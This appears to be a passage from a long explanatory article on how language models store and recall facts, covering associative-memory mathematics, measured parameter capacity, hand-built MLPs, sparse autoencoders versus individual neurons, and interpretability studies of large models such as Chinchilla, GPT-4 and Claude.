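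A commenter called LawrenceC agreed with much of the pessimism, and added that language models can often repeat arbitrary test strings, which have no structure to explain. He hoped that nothing interesting in a model's thinking depends mainly on such memorisation. If so, we could understand the circuits that use facts without understanding how the model looks them up. This may be good enough for safety research, but it would leave recall unexplained.

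Another reply to the team's argument is that there may be a short explanation of how the lookup works even if nobody can shorten the table itself, as with the telephone directory. Beckmann suggests the form this explanation could take. A weight matrix can link one direction in activation space to another even if both are spread over many neurons, so a fact doesn't need its own neuron. The mathematics of associative memory describes how one matrix can hold many such links.

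### A matrix that stores a thousand facts

Give each subject a key k and its attribute a value v, both of them vectors. (Vectors are columns again, as in the formula for ROME.) An associative memory adds up value times key over all N facts:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_N k_Nᵀ

Each term is a full matrix. Its entry in row a and column b is the a-th number in the value times the b-th number in the key. To look up subject j, multiply W by its key:

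W k_j = v_j (k_j · k_j) + the sum of v_i (k_i · k_j) over all other facts i

If every key has length 1, the first part is v_j, the value we want. The rest is interference from the other facts, and it disappears if all the keys are perpendicular to each other.

Suppose there are 1,000 facts and 1,000 dimensions, and all the keys and values have length 1 and point in random directions. The dot product of two such vectors is typically around 1/√1,000, or about 0.03, in size, and can be positive or negative. A candidate answer's score is the dot product of its value with W k_j, much as a model scores words with its unembedding matrix.

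The right answer gets 1 from its own fact. Each of the other 999 facts adds the product of two small overlaps, about 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.001. These products have random signs, so they mostly cancel and add up to about √999 × 0.001, or 0.03. The right answer therefore scores 1, give or take 0.03. A wrong answer gets the same background noise plus two overlaps of about 0.03, one between its value and the right value and one between its key and the key in use, so it scores 0, give or take 0.055.

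The same matrix can hold more facts than it has dimensions, up to a point:

| Facts stored | Right answer | Typical wrong answer | Highest wrong answer, typically |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 ± 0.03 | 0 ± 0.055 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 1 ± 0.10 | 0 ± 0.11 | 0.42 |
| 100,000 | 1 ± 0.32 | 0 ± 0.32 | 1.4 |

With 10,000 facts, the memory still gets practically everything right. With 100,000, some wrong answer usually scores higher than the right one.

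Every fact contributes to every weight in this matrix. With 1,000 facts, a typical weight is about 0.03 in size, and each fact contributes only about 0.001 to it. Deleting a single weight has almost no effect, so a researcher who switched off the weights one at a time would find nothing, even though a one-line formula describes the whole matrix. If we deleted a random half of the million weights, right answers would score about 0.5 and wrong ones about 0 ± 0.03, so the matrix would still recall every fact.

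But this formula doesn't let us read the list of facts from W, because different lists can produce the same matrix. In two dimensions, storing (1, 0) → (1, 0) and (0, 1) → (0, 1) gives the identity matrix, and so does storing (0.6, 0.8) → (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) → (−0.8, 0.6). To find out what W holds about the Eiffel Tower, we need the tower's key, which in a language model we would normally get by running the model on the name. So even if we understood the storage method perfectly, we would need a list of subjects to try before we could list the facts.

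*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* proves that the number of facts such a matrix can hold grows in proportion to its number of weights, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes that keys and values are random and that no two subjects share an answer. If many subjects share an answer, as many landmarks share a country, the capacity may be as low as the number of dimensions.

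The paper also proves that an MLP with one hidden layer can store a number of facts proportional to its number of weights. In its construction, the neurons in effect raise the overlap between two keys to a power. This greatly reduces interference, because an overlap of 0.03 becomes about 0.001 when squared, while the overlap of a key with itself stays at 1. Training could plausibly produce something similar, since a single step of gradient descent on a simple objective already gives the sum of value times key. However, the theory doesn't determine where a model would store its facts, because either the attention matrices or the MLP can hold all of them in the paper's one-layer transformer.

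### How many facts fit

Experiments also show that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on invented biographies of up to 20 million people. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. Given the number of possible values for each, these details amount to about 47 bits per person, not counting the name.

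Models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit when it presented each fact 100 times. Rounding the finished weights to 8 bits each did not reduce their capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. With 1,000 presentations, even models without MLP layers came close to 2 bits, so a transformer can evidently store facts outside its MLP layers.

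Storing the countries of a million landmarks takes 7.6 million bits, which would fit into 3.8 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter. That is less than a fifth of one MLP layer in the largest GPT-2, although the model would also need capacity to recognise the landmarks' names.

The same figure counts against the idea that each fact has its own neuron. A neuron in that model has 3,200 weights, enough to store 6,400 bits, or more than 800 facts about countries, so reserving one for the tower's country would waste nearly all of its capacity. But real models may have spare capacity. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, and presented each useful fact 100 times, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. A model trained on web text may therefore store far fewer facts per weight than one trained only on biographies.

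Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. They measured memorisation as the number of bits saved by using the model to compress the strings. As they added more strings, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision did not increase how much the models could memorise.

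*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines these two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and uses recall of facts to estimate the size of models whose makers don't disclose it. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter in small transformers trained on random labels, which it describes as what training achieved, not as an upper limit.

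A trained model's storage method must be efficient enough to reach the measured capacity figures, but many different methods could reach them.

### Building a layer from a formula

One way to learn how an MLP could store facts efficiently is to write its weights by hand. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, presented a construction that does this. In July 2026, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, followed it with a simpler one. ("Hebbian" refers here to a memory built by adding up value times key.)

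They use a gated MLP, a type common in current language models, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of its input:

MLP(x) = B((Ax) ⊙ (Gx))

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. Most real models also apply a function to one of the readings. The basic recipe has three steps.

1. Fill A and G with random numbers.
2. For each subject's key k_i, calculate the neuron activations φ_i = (Ak_i) ⊙ (Gk_i).
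3. Set B to the sum of v_i φ_iᵀ over all facts.

B is then an associative memory whose keys are patterns of neuron activation. Apart from a constant factor, the whole layer's output for an input x is approximately the sum of v_i (k_i · x)² over all facts. Without any training, the layer compares x with every stored subject and adds up the answers, each weighted by its squared overlap.

Garcia and colleagues prove how well this works by looking at the margin, which is the right answer's lead over its closest competitor. If the keys and values are spread evenly in all directions, the smallest margin for any fact is at least

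1 − C √(F log F / (m d))

where F is the number of facts, m the number of neurons, d the number of dimensions and C a constant. The margin is positive once m × d exceeds C² F log F. Since A, G and B have m × d weights each, the layer needs a number of weights proportional to F log F.

No other method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor, because choosing one of F possible answers for each of F subjects takes F log₂ F bits, and each weight can hold only a fixed number of bits. The construction is slightly further from this limit than the formula suggests, since the formula counts weights as exact numbers. With limited precision, the construction needs an additional logarithmic factor in total bits. Real embeddings also tend to cluster instead of spreading evenly, and Garcia and colleagues derive penalties for clustering that raise the number of weights required.

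A positive margin is enough for correct recall when the layer receives the exact key, but attention delivers a slightly distorted one. Garcia and colleagues tested this with a small transformer that had to pick a key out of irrelevant tokens and recall its value. When they inserted an MLP that stored every fact correctly but with tiny margins, the transformer made mistakes. It became reliable only once the margins were well above zero. Garcia and colleagues also prove that a one-layer transformer can use the constructed MLP at the same rate of F log F, provided that the distortion stays within a limit.

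They also edited facts by replacing the whole MLP. They trained a one-layer transformer to answer questions about who wrote particular books, using a frozen MLP that stored the facts. When they swapped in an MLP with a tenth of the facts changed, the transformer scored 0.999 on a combined measure of edited facts, unedited facts and paraphrases. AlphaEdit, the best of the existing methods they tried, scored 0.550. They had trained the MLPs in this test by gradient descent, but MLPs built by formula also scored above 0.98. Editing is evidently easy when all the facts are in one replaceable part. An ordinary language model has no such part, because its MLP layers also do other work and the facts may be spread over several of them.

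### From a possible method to the real one

In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, a blog post about the construction, Garcia and colleagues call their approach "constructive, rather than mechanistic, interpretability". They can say exactly how an MLP they built stores facts, but this doesn't establish how Pythia stores the sports of 1,500 athletes.

Trained MLPs store facts more efficiently than the construction does, which suggests that training does something else. Even the best variant of the construction, which chooses A and G to fit the keys and values instead of at random, needs about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as an MLP trained by gradient descent to store the same number of facts. Inside a one-layer transformer, the gap is at most a factor of three. An earlier construction needs 10 to 104 times as many parameters as the new one. But the formula for the new construction still doesn't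 show how training uses the weights more efficiently.

One of the paper's theorems seems to close the gap, since it shows that any MLP, trained or not, can be rewritten as an associative memory. Take any set of inputs x_i and record the MLP's outputs y_i. Write φ(x) for the neuron activations and S for the average of φ(x_i) φ(x_i)ᵀ over all F inputs. Then for every input z,

MLP(z) = (1/F) × the sum of y_i φ(x_i)ᵀ S⁻¹ φ(z)

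This holds because each y_i is B φ(x_i), so the sum divided by F is B S S⁻¹ φ(z), and S cancels out. The inputs can be random vectors instead of facts the model learned, as long as there are enough of them for S to have an inverse. The theorem is useful for designing memories, but like the older comparison of MLP layers to keys and values, it can't show what training stored.

The construction also puts the whole lookup in one layer. In Pythia, the lookup took five layers that depended on one another, and the theory doesn't explain why. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers constructed MLPs in a single-layer transformer, and leave pretrained language models to future work.

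If Pythia recalls facts using an associative memory, it should confuse subjects whose keys are similar, and its answer for an unfamiliar name should be a blend of the answers for the names that most resemble it. Researchers could test this by recording the keys of Pythia's 1,500 athletes, building a memory from them by formula, and checking whether it makes the same mistakes as Pythia on names not used to build it. If it predicted those mistakes better than an ordinary classifier trained on the same vectors, that would be evidence about the rule Pythia uses, even though nobody could say what any single weight contributes.

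## Neurons or learned features as the units of explanation

When Google DeepMind tried to explain how Pythia recalls an athlete's sport, even the neuron that was easiest to interpret contributed only a little to the answer. By then, many researchers had concluded that neurons were the wrong units to study and were training second networks to find better ones. Several groups returned to neurons in 2026. Factual recall is a hard test of that approach, partly because researchers had rejected neurons on the grounds that a fact seems to depend on too many of them to interpret.

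### The argument from superposition

Elhage and colleagues' superposition hypothesis gave researchers a reason to expect neurons in a language model's MLP layers to be uninterpretable.

1. A model predicts text better if it keeps track of more features than it has neurons. There are more landmarks, people and turns of phrase in the world than neurons in an MLP layer.
2. If two unrelated features each occur in one passage in a thousand, they occur together in only about one in a million, so the model gains more from the extra features than it loses to interference.
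3. A layer with 6,400 neurons has only 6,400 axes, so most of the directions must run diagonally between them. A typical feature then involves many neurons, and a typical neuron takes part in many features.
4. Features that share a neuron need have nothing in common except that they rarely meet. Researchers should therefore stop looking for what unites them and look for the directions.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* illustrates this with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Thinking about cats and chairs would not reveal why neuron 1 responds to both. If each neuron can only be on or off, a text with a cat and a chair switches on all three, as does one with a cat and bread, so the code works only as long as such combinations are rare.

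Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition in toy networks, but a polysemantic neuron in a real model doesn't prove that the model uses superposition. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other possible causes of polysemanticity. For example, a model may have no more features than neurons but represent them in directions that don't line up with individual neurons. In a layer with two neurons, features in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so they don't interfere, yet each neuron responds to both.

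### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the directions from a large collection of recorded activations. In its original form, it turns an activation vector x into a list of feature activations f, then tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

The list f is much longer than x. If x has 1,600 numbers, an SAE eight times as wide has 12,800 features. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the two b's are constant terms. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

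loss = |x − x̂|² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + f₁₂₈₀₀)

The squared term measures how badly the SAE reconstructs the activations. The other term penalizes feature activation, so that most features stay at zero on any one token, and λ sets the balance between the two. Each direction has length 1, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking the feature activations and lengthening the directions to compensate. Later versions replace this penalty with other ways of keeping most features inactive.

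An invented example has two dimensions and three features. The direction for "France" is (1, 0), for "landmark" (0, 1), and for "Eiffel Tower" (0.6, 0.8). The model's activation at "Tower" is (3, 4), and λ is 1.

| Feature activations | Rebuilt vector | Squared error | Charge | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France 3, landmark 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Eiffel Tower 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Eiffel Tower 4.5 | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

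The last row has the lowest loss, so a well-trained SAE will represent the activation with only the "Eiffel Tower" feature. Researchers want simple descriptions like this, but this one has two problems. The first is that the SAE reconstructs the vector with some error, even though its features could reconstruct it exactly. The second, which researchers call absorption, is that the "France" feature stays at zero on a landmark in France, so anyone who collected all the passages that activate that feature would miss the tower.

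In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. The model's neurons were harder to interpret. Cammarata recounts that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on the project's rubric, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about it. Researchers have since trained SAEs on GPT-4 and, as described in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, on Claude 3 Sonnet.

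### Doubts about learned features

Researchers have also trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. The features looked about as good as those from trained models by the usual overall measures. This may be because the text itself already contains features in superposition and a random network largely preserves them. Some features from trained models clearly reflect something the model learned, but an average interpretability score doesn't identify them. A feature that activates on "Eiffel Tower" is therefore poor evidence of stored knowledge, because the words alone could produce it. A feature that activates on the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre but not on the Colosseum is better evidence, because the names don't show which landmarks are in France.

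Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, list further drawbacks of SAEs. An SAE only approximates the model, and nobody can interpret what it leaves out. In the standard way of evaluating circuits, this remainder can become part of the circuit if it matters enough. A circuit for the Eiffel Tower might then include a component labelled "error", which could contain some of the information about France. The list of features also depends on the SAE's size, which the researcher chooses. A small SAE may have one feature for France where a larger one has separate features for French cities, French food and so on. Applying SAEs throughout a model's training also takes a lot of extra computation.

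SAEs have also disappointed in practice. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training set. Simple linear probes on the raw activations did better, and the team made SAE research a lower priority. *Methodological disaster zone* cites a similar result from AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in language models and steering the models with them, on which SAEs did worse than even simple baselines.

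Probes have an advantage in these comparisons because they learn from labelled examples, while SAEs find features without labels. A feature could also be part of the model's computation and still be a mediocre detector of harmful prompts. These results are therefore weaker evidence about whether SAEs can explain recall than about whether they are useful enough to justify the effort. But they did remove one reason to accept the approximation.

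### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues questioned the belief that a circuit made of neurons has to be much larger than one made of SAE features. Their main test was of subject-verb agreement, where Llama 3.1 8B had to continue phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". They scored each neuron or feature by how much it contributed to the gap between the two verbs' logits. They then kept the highest-scoring ones, replaced the others with their average activations, and measured how much of the gap remained. They also did the reverse, removing only the highest-scoring ones to see whether the gap disappeared.

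Earlier comparisons had represented neurons by the MLP layer's output, the vector it adds to the residual stream. The individual numbers in that vector need not mean anything, because one can rotate the residual stream without changing the model's behaviour. The neurons' own axes are special because the layer applies its function g to each neuron separately, so rotating the activations changes the result. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), but rotating (1, −1) anticlockwise by 45 degrees, applying ReLU and rotating back gives (1, −1). Circuits built from activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits built from outputs.

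A better scoring method closed most of the remaining gap with SAEs. The usual method, which resembles the one Dai, Dong and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons, is slow and noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues instead froze the non-linear parts of the model at their values for the prompt, so that one backward pass could score every neuron. With this method, about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's about 459,000 neurons did nearly as well as the whole model, and removing them almost eliminated the gap.

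The circuit is so small partly because the score measures only what differs between a singular and a plural sentence, so it leaves out neurons that do the same work in both. Even a small circuit could consist of 200 neurons that nobody understands.

The other case study is closer to factual recall. Arora and colleagues looked in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B for the steps from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, which Anthropic had earlier traced in Claude with learned features. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and changed the model's answer by steering those neurons. At least for this kind of fact, researchers could find the intermediate step without training a second network.

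### One job per neuron

Cammarata went further in his October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known cases. He now says the famous neuron for cat faces and car fronts detects V shapes. According to Hindustan Times, the neuron also responds to foxes and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face.

He also retrained InceptionV1, the image model this neuron came from, with ordinary improvements to its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were in the new version, which had the same size and training data. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had broader neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger model had several for particular kinds. Superposition would instead predict that neurons in small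 models combine unrelated things.

This is a good argument about one family of image models. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reached the opposite conclusion about AlexNet, another early image model. Its neurons gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet also has an old architecture, but we can't assume that language models behave like his improved InceptionV1.

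For language models, he relies on audits of neurons. The figures below are from the first published version of his essay, which he revised on 30 October.

| | 2023 project | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 1.7% interpretable | about 70% with one main meaning | about 90% with one main job |
| What it counts | Neurons | Neurons | Neuron poles |
| Which ones | All 307,200 in GPT-2 XL | A random sample of 500 | A preliminary audit |

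A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. In many recent models, a neuron can be strongly positive on some tokens and strongly negative on others. Since a neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the output, the two signs push the output in opposite directions and may have different jobs. Of the remaining poles in Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 7 percent have two related jobs and that he does not yet understand 2 to 4 percent.

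The 1.7 and 90 percent figures in the table are not directly comparable, according to thezvi. They come from different models. Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately also raises the later score, because a neuron with one clear role when positive and another when negative counts as two successes. The earlier project would have treated it as a single neuron with two meanings.

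The comparison within GPT-2 XL avoids these two problems, but the standard also changed. In 2023, a language model wrote a description of each neuron, and the project scored each description by how well a model could use it to predict the neuron's activations. In the new audits, the test is whether a neuron has one main job. Cammarata acknowledges that the answer depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. Sampling error matters much less, at about 4 percentage points either way with 500 neurons.

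Neel Nanda doubts that such explanations can be complete. IBTimes UK reports that he also finds the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University was harsher, saying that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch.

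Nanda has a point, because with enough ingenuity one can find something in common between any two things. But a description that came from ingenuity alone should fail on new examples. thezvi quotes the essay's example of a neuron in a frontier model that responded mostly to "pr" but also to some Bengali text and encoded web addresses. When Cammarata translated the Bengali and decoded the addresses, he found words with "pr" there too. That result is hard to dismiss as a loose definition, though it comes from one neuron that he chose himself.

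### Predicting a neuron from its description

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026), tests descriptions more systematically. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer of such a model, a router sends every token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts.

They first tested how many neurons matter at once by setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations to zero for each token. The model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

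They then looked at what makes each neuron fire and which later components use its output, and grouped the cases with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but some were polysemantic. The appendix describes a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

For the last test, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A language model then used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, and it was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text. It also used them to simulate the neuron's activation token by token in passages where the neuron was highly active. These simulated values undid 73 percent of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. The descriptions could also be used to write text that activated neurons more strongly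 than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

These results are much better than an explanation fitted after the fact, and they partly answer Nanda's complaint about loose definitions. But 95 percent is less impressive for a neuron that rarely fires. If a neuron fires in one passage in a hundred and the judge makes both kinds of error 5 percent of the time, then out of 10,000 passages the judge will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495. Only 16 percent of the flagged passages will be ones where the neuron fired. The simulation also replaced neurons one at a time. Explaining a fact that depends on dozens of neurons would require dozens of simulations, and their errors would accumulate.

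*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) challenges the first result, pointing out that Tigges and colleagues left untouched the shared expert, which processes every token. With this expert included, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8 percent. When all the neurons are ranked together, it needs 12 percent to stay within the same rise in loss.

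The group then measured 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, allowing each the same 2.9 percent rise. In every family that doesn't use mixture-of-experts, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This was the group's first post, and it had no replies on the day it appeared.

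Nobody can read through 286,000 neurons to explain one word. Arora and colleagues' figure of 200 is compatible with this one, because those 200 neurons preserve only the model's choice between two verb forms, while the 286,000 preserve everything it predicts at a token. For the Eiffel Tower, the number should be closer to 200 if we ask only why the model prefers "France" to "Italy". We will need many more neurons if we ask why it answers with a country at all, in English, at that point in the sentence.

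### Facts spread over readable neurons

The neuron study that bears most directly on recall is *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic published on 23 November 2026. They address three objections to studying neurons: a single neuron often fires on unrelated inputs, representations change from layer to layer, and facts seem to involve many neurons. For each objection, they examine both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output, and they test their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

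Their example of the first objection is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that makes "John" more likely in two prompts. One is about a password-cracking program, which is called John the Ripper, and the other is about the author of the fourth Gospel, who is John by tradition. The neuron looks clearly polysemantic if judged only by its inputs, and an automated description of what activates it doesn't include "John".

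This neuron has its effect when its activation is negative, so the layer subtracts the neuron's fixed vector instead of adding it. Someone who read only the vector would infer the opposite of what the neuron does on these prompts. Cammarata describes a similar oversight with a neuron for the Titanic. Many of its seemingly unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", and his tool missed the connection because it analyzed only the preceding text.

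Shone and Dunlap interpret the neurons' output vectors with a read-out tool called the J-lens. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. We would expect such mixtures to be common if features shared neurons at random, so their rarity is evidence against the last step of the superposition argument, at least for outputs. This evidence depends on the J-lens being able to detect a weak second concept alongside a strong one. It also doesn't establish what a neuron responds to, since the neuron for "John" adds one concept but has at least two unrelated triggers.

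On the second objection, they found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If a neuron in layer 12 and another in layer 25 both add "France", their vectors should be similar enough to recognise as the same contribution. Work on the tuned lens had suggested that a feature may have different directions at different depths, which would force researchers to work out what directions mean separately for each layer.

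The third objection concerns facts, and Shone and Dunlap partly agree with the critics. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so they conclude that facts, "although distributed, are still readable". They describe recall as taking several interpretable paths.

A simple example shows how both can be true. Suppose "France" leads "Italy" by 5 points on the Eiffel Tower prompt, and 40 neurons each contribute 0.2 points to this lead. Each neuron may be easy to label, perhaps as "French places" or "Paris". Yet silencing any one of them leaves a lead of 4.8, and 26 must be silenced before "Italy" scores higher, or more if other parts of the model compensate for the loss.

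This is further evidence against the claim that about four knowledge neurons express each fact. The several paths also fit Hochman and colleagues' finding that Llama 3.1 8B can often retrieve the same fact through different sets of layers. However, the neurons that matter for the tower don't look like a random collection, so the result doesn't support the pessimistic view that distributed facts must be impossible to interpret.

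How reassuring this is depends on what "related" means, and the word is about as vague as "one main job". A neuron that pushes the model toward answering "France" is related to the Eiffel Tower's location, but equally to the Louvre's and to the origin of camembert. Finding it among the neurons behind the answer confirms that they are relevant to the subject, but doesn't show where the model stores the link between the Eiffel Tower and France.

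The neuron for "John" has the same limitation. It is in layer 28 of 32, so it is quite possible that earlier layers had already worked out the answer in both prompts and that this neuron only helped to express it. Niu, Liu and colleagues criticized knowledge neurons in this way, and thought they tracked words that occur together. The fact that John wrote the fourth Gospel would then be in whatever activates the neuron. Switching the neuron off would also be a bad way to remove the fact, because it would weaken the model's recall of the password cracker.

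### When every part has a label

Even perfect labels would not explain how the parts work together. Suppose, in a last invented example, that a model has three neurons with the flawless labels "Eiffel Tower", "Paris" and "France", and that the third gets its activation from the other two:

France = ReLU(a × Tower + b × Paris)

On a prompt about the tower, the first two neurons both have an activation of 1. Three different choices of weights then give the same answer:

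| Weights | France, normally | France, with "Paris" switched off |
|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 0 | 2 | 2 |
| a = 0, b = 2 | 2 | 0 |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the top row, the model stores the tower's country directly. In the middle row, it derives the country from the city, and in the bottom row it does some of each. The labels and the output are the same in all three rows, so we can distinguish them only by examining the weights or running an experiment that interferes with a neuron.

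Cammarata reports that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, while Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, according to *Media Monitor*, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models. Both estimates could be roughly right if Cammarata's is about labels and Hilton's is about computations.

The 2026 studies do more than label neurons. Arora and colleagues steered the neurons that link a city to its state and changed the model's answer, the kind of experiment that distinguishes the rows of the table. Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's modes by its connections to other parts of the model. Shone and Dunlap changed neurons to check which ones a fact depends on. Of the four questions about recall, these studies make progress on which components carry the information, and some progress on the route it takes.

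To explain the rule that takes the model from "Eiffel Tower" to "France", one would also have to trace the labelled neurons back to the words of the name and show why this combination of tokens activates the neurons for France when "Trevi Fountain" doesn't. Google DeepMind's argument about pure lookup applies here, because the early neurons may have no better description than a list of names. A label like "John" works because the neuron's output is a familiar word, but the intermediate steps of a lookup may not correspond to anything so familiar.

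Researchers can still use readable neurons to answer some questions about stored facts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the neurons helped show how they hid it. This required recognising the knowledge inside the model, but not knowing how the weights stored it.

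## Whether the methods work on models of GPT-4's size and beyond

Most of the evidence on factual recall comes from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Sceptics expect the same methods to fail on much larger models, which have more parts and should take more work to explain. Researchers have tried several of the methods on large commercial models and found concepts and intermediate steps that people can recognise. But nobody has explained how a model as large as GPT-4 recalls which country a landmark is in.

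Newer models have also overtaken GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so explaining a model of its size would not settle whether the methods work on current ones. The table lists the main studies of large models, though OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the sizes of theirs.

| Model | Parameters | Method | What researchers explained | What they did not explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2023) | 70 billion | Patching attention heads and MLP layers | Which components pick the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | What exactly those components represent, and how the model knows the answer |
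| GPT-4 (2024) | Not published | Sparse autoencoder with 16 million features | Some of the concepts active at one layer | How the concepts arise and interact |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | Not published | Sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features | Concepts at the middle layer, including some that recur across languages and images | How the concepts arise and interact |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (2025) | Not published | Attribution graphs, which trace how features influence each other | Intermediate steps on selected prompts | Why attention heads attend where they do, and most of the prompts tried |
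| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 (2026) | Not published | Reading, swapping and removing concepts with the J-lens | That the models use intermediate concepts they never write down | How the early layers look up a fact |

### Choosing a letter in Chinchilla

Hendrycks and Hiscott's warning about labour and scale refers to *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), which examined how DeepMind's Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. One question asks when, according to Marx, religion would disappear. The model has to know that the right option is the one about a socialist revolution, and then give that option's letter, C. Lieberum and colleagues investigated only the choice of letter. This is a good test of scale because smaller models can't do it. The 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla picked the right letter 26 percent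 of the time, about chance, while the 70-billion-parameter version managed 68 percent.

The researchers calculated how much each attention head and MLP layer adds directly to the logit for the letter of the correct answer. Chinchilla has 5,120 heads and 80 MLP layers, and 45 of these 5,200 components supplied 80 percent of the positive contributions. Copying the outputs of all 45 from one question into a run on another recovered most of the model's performance. So the standard methods could find the relevant components in a model about 600 times as large as GPT-2 small.

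Lieberum and colleagues call some of the 45 heads correct letter heads. These attend from the end of the prompt to the right letter and copy it. The vector at the letter C can't contain the text of that option, because the text comes later in the prompt, so the heads must get information about the right option from elsewhere. Much of it seems to come through a head in layer 24, which carries it from the text of the right option to the end of the prompt.

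Working out what the correct letter heads represent was harder. Lieberum and colleagues compressed the vectors that these heads compare into just three dimensions without harming performance. They guessed that these dimensions encode a position in a list, such as "third item". The guess held up when they changed the punctuation between the options or removed the opening sentence. But when they relabelled the options with random letters, such as O, E, B and P, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the effect. With the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, Chinchilla did badly at the task and the heads no longer seemed to contribute. The heads therefore seem to respond partly to the position in the list and partly to the letters A to D themselves.

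Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that this explanation is incomplete, but the model's size may have little to do with it, since the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small also failed its hardest test. For factual recall, a bigger limitation is that Lieberum and colleagues left the retrieval of knowledge for future work and didn't look inside the MLP layers, so their explanation starts after the model has recalled the answer.

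### Features in GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers can train an SAE without choosing a task first, which makes it attractive for studying a model that does thousands of things. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens of text. The activations came from the residual stream at a single layer, five-sixths of the way through the network. The SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero, instead of penalising active features.

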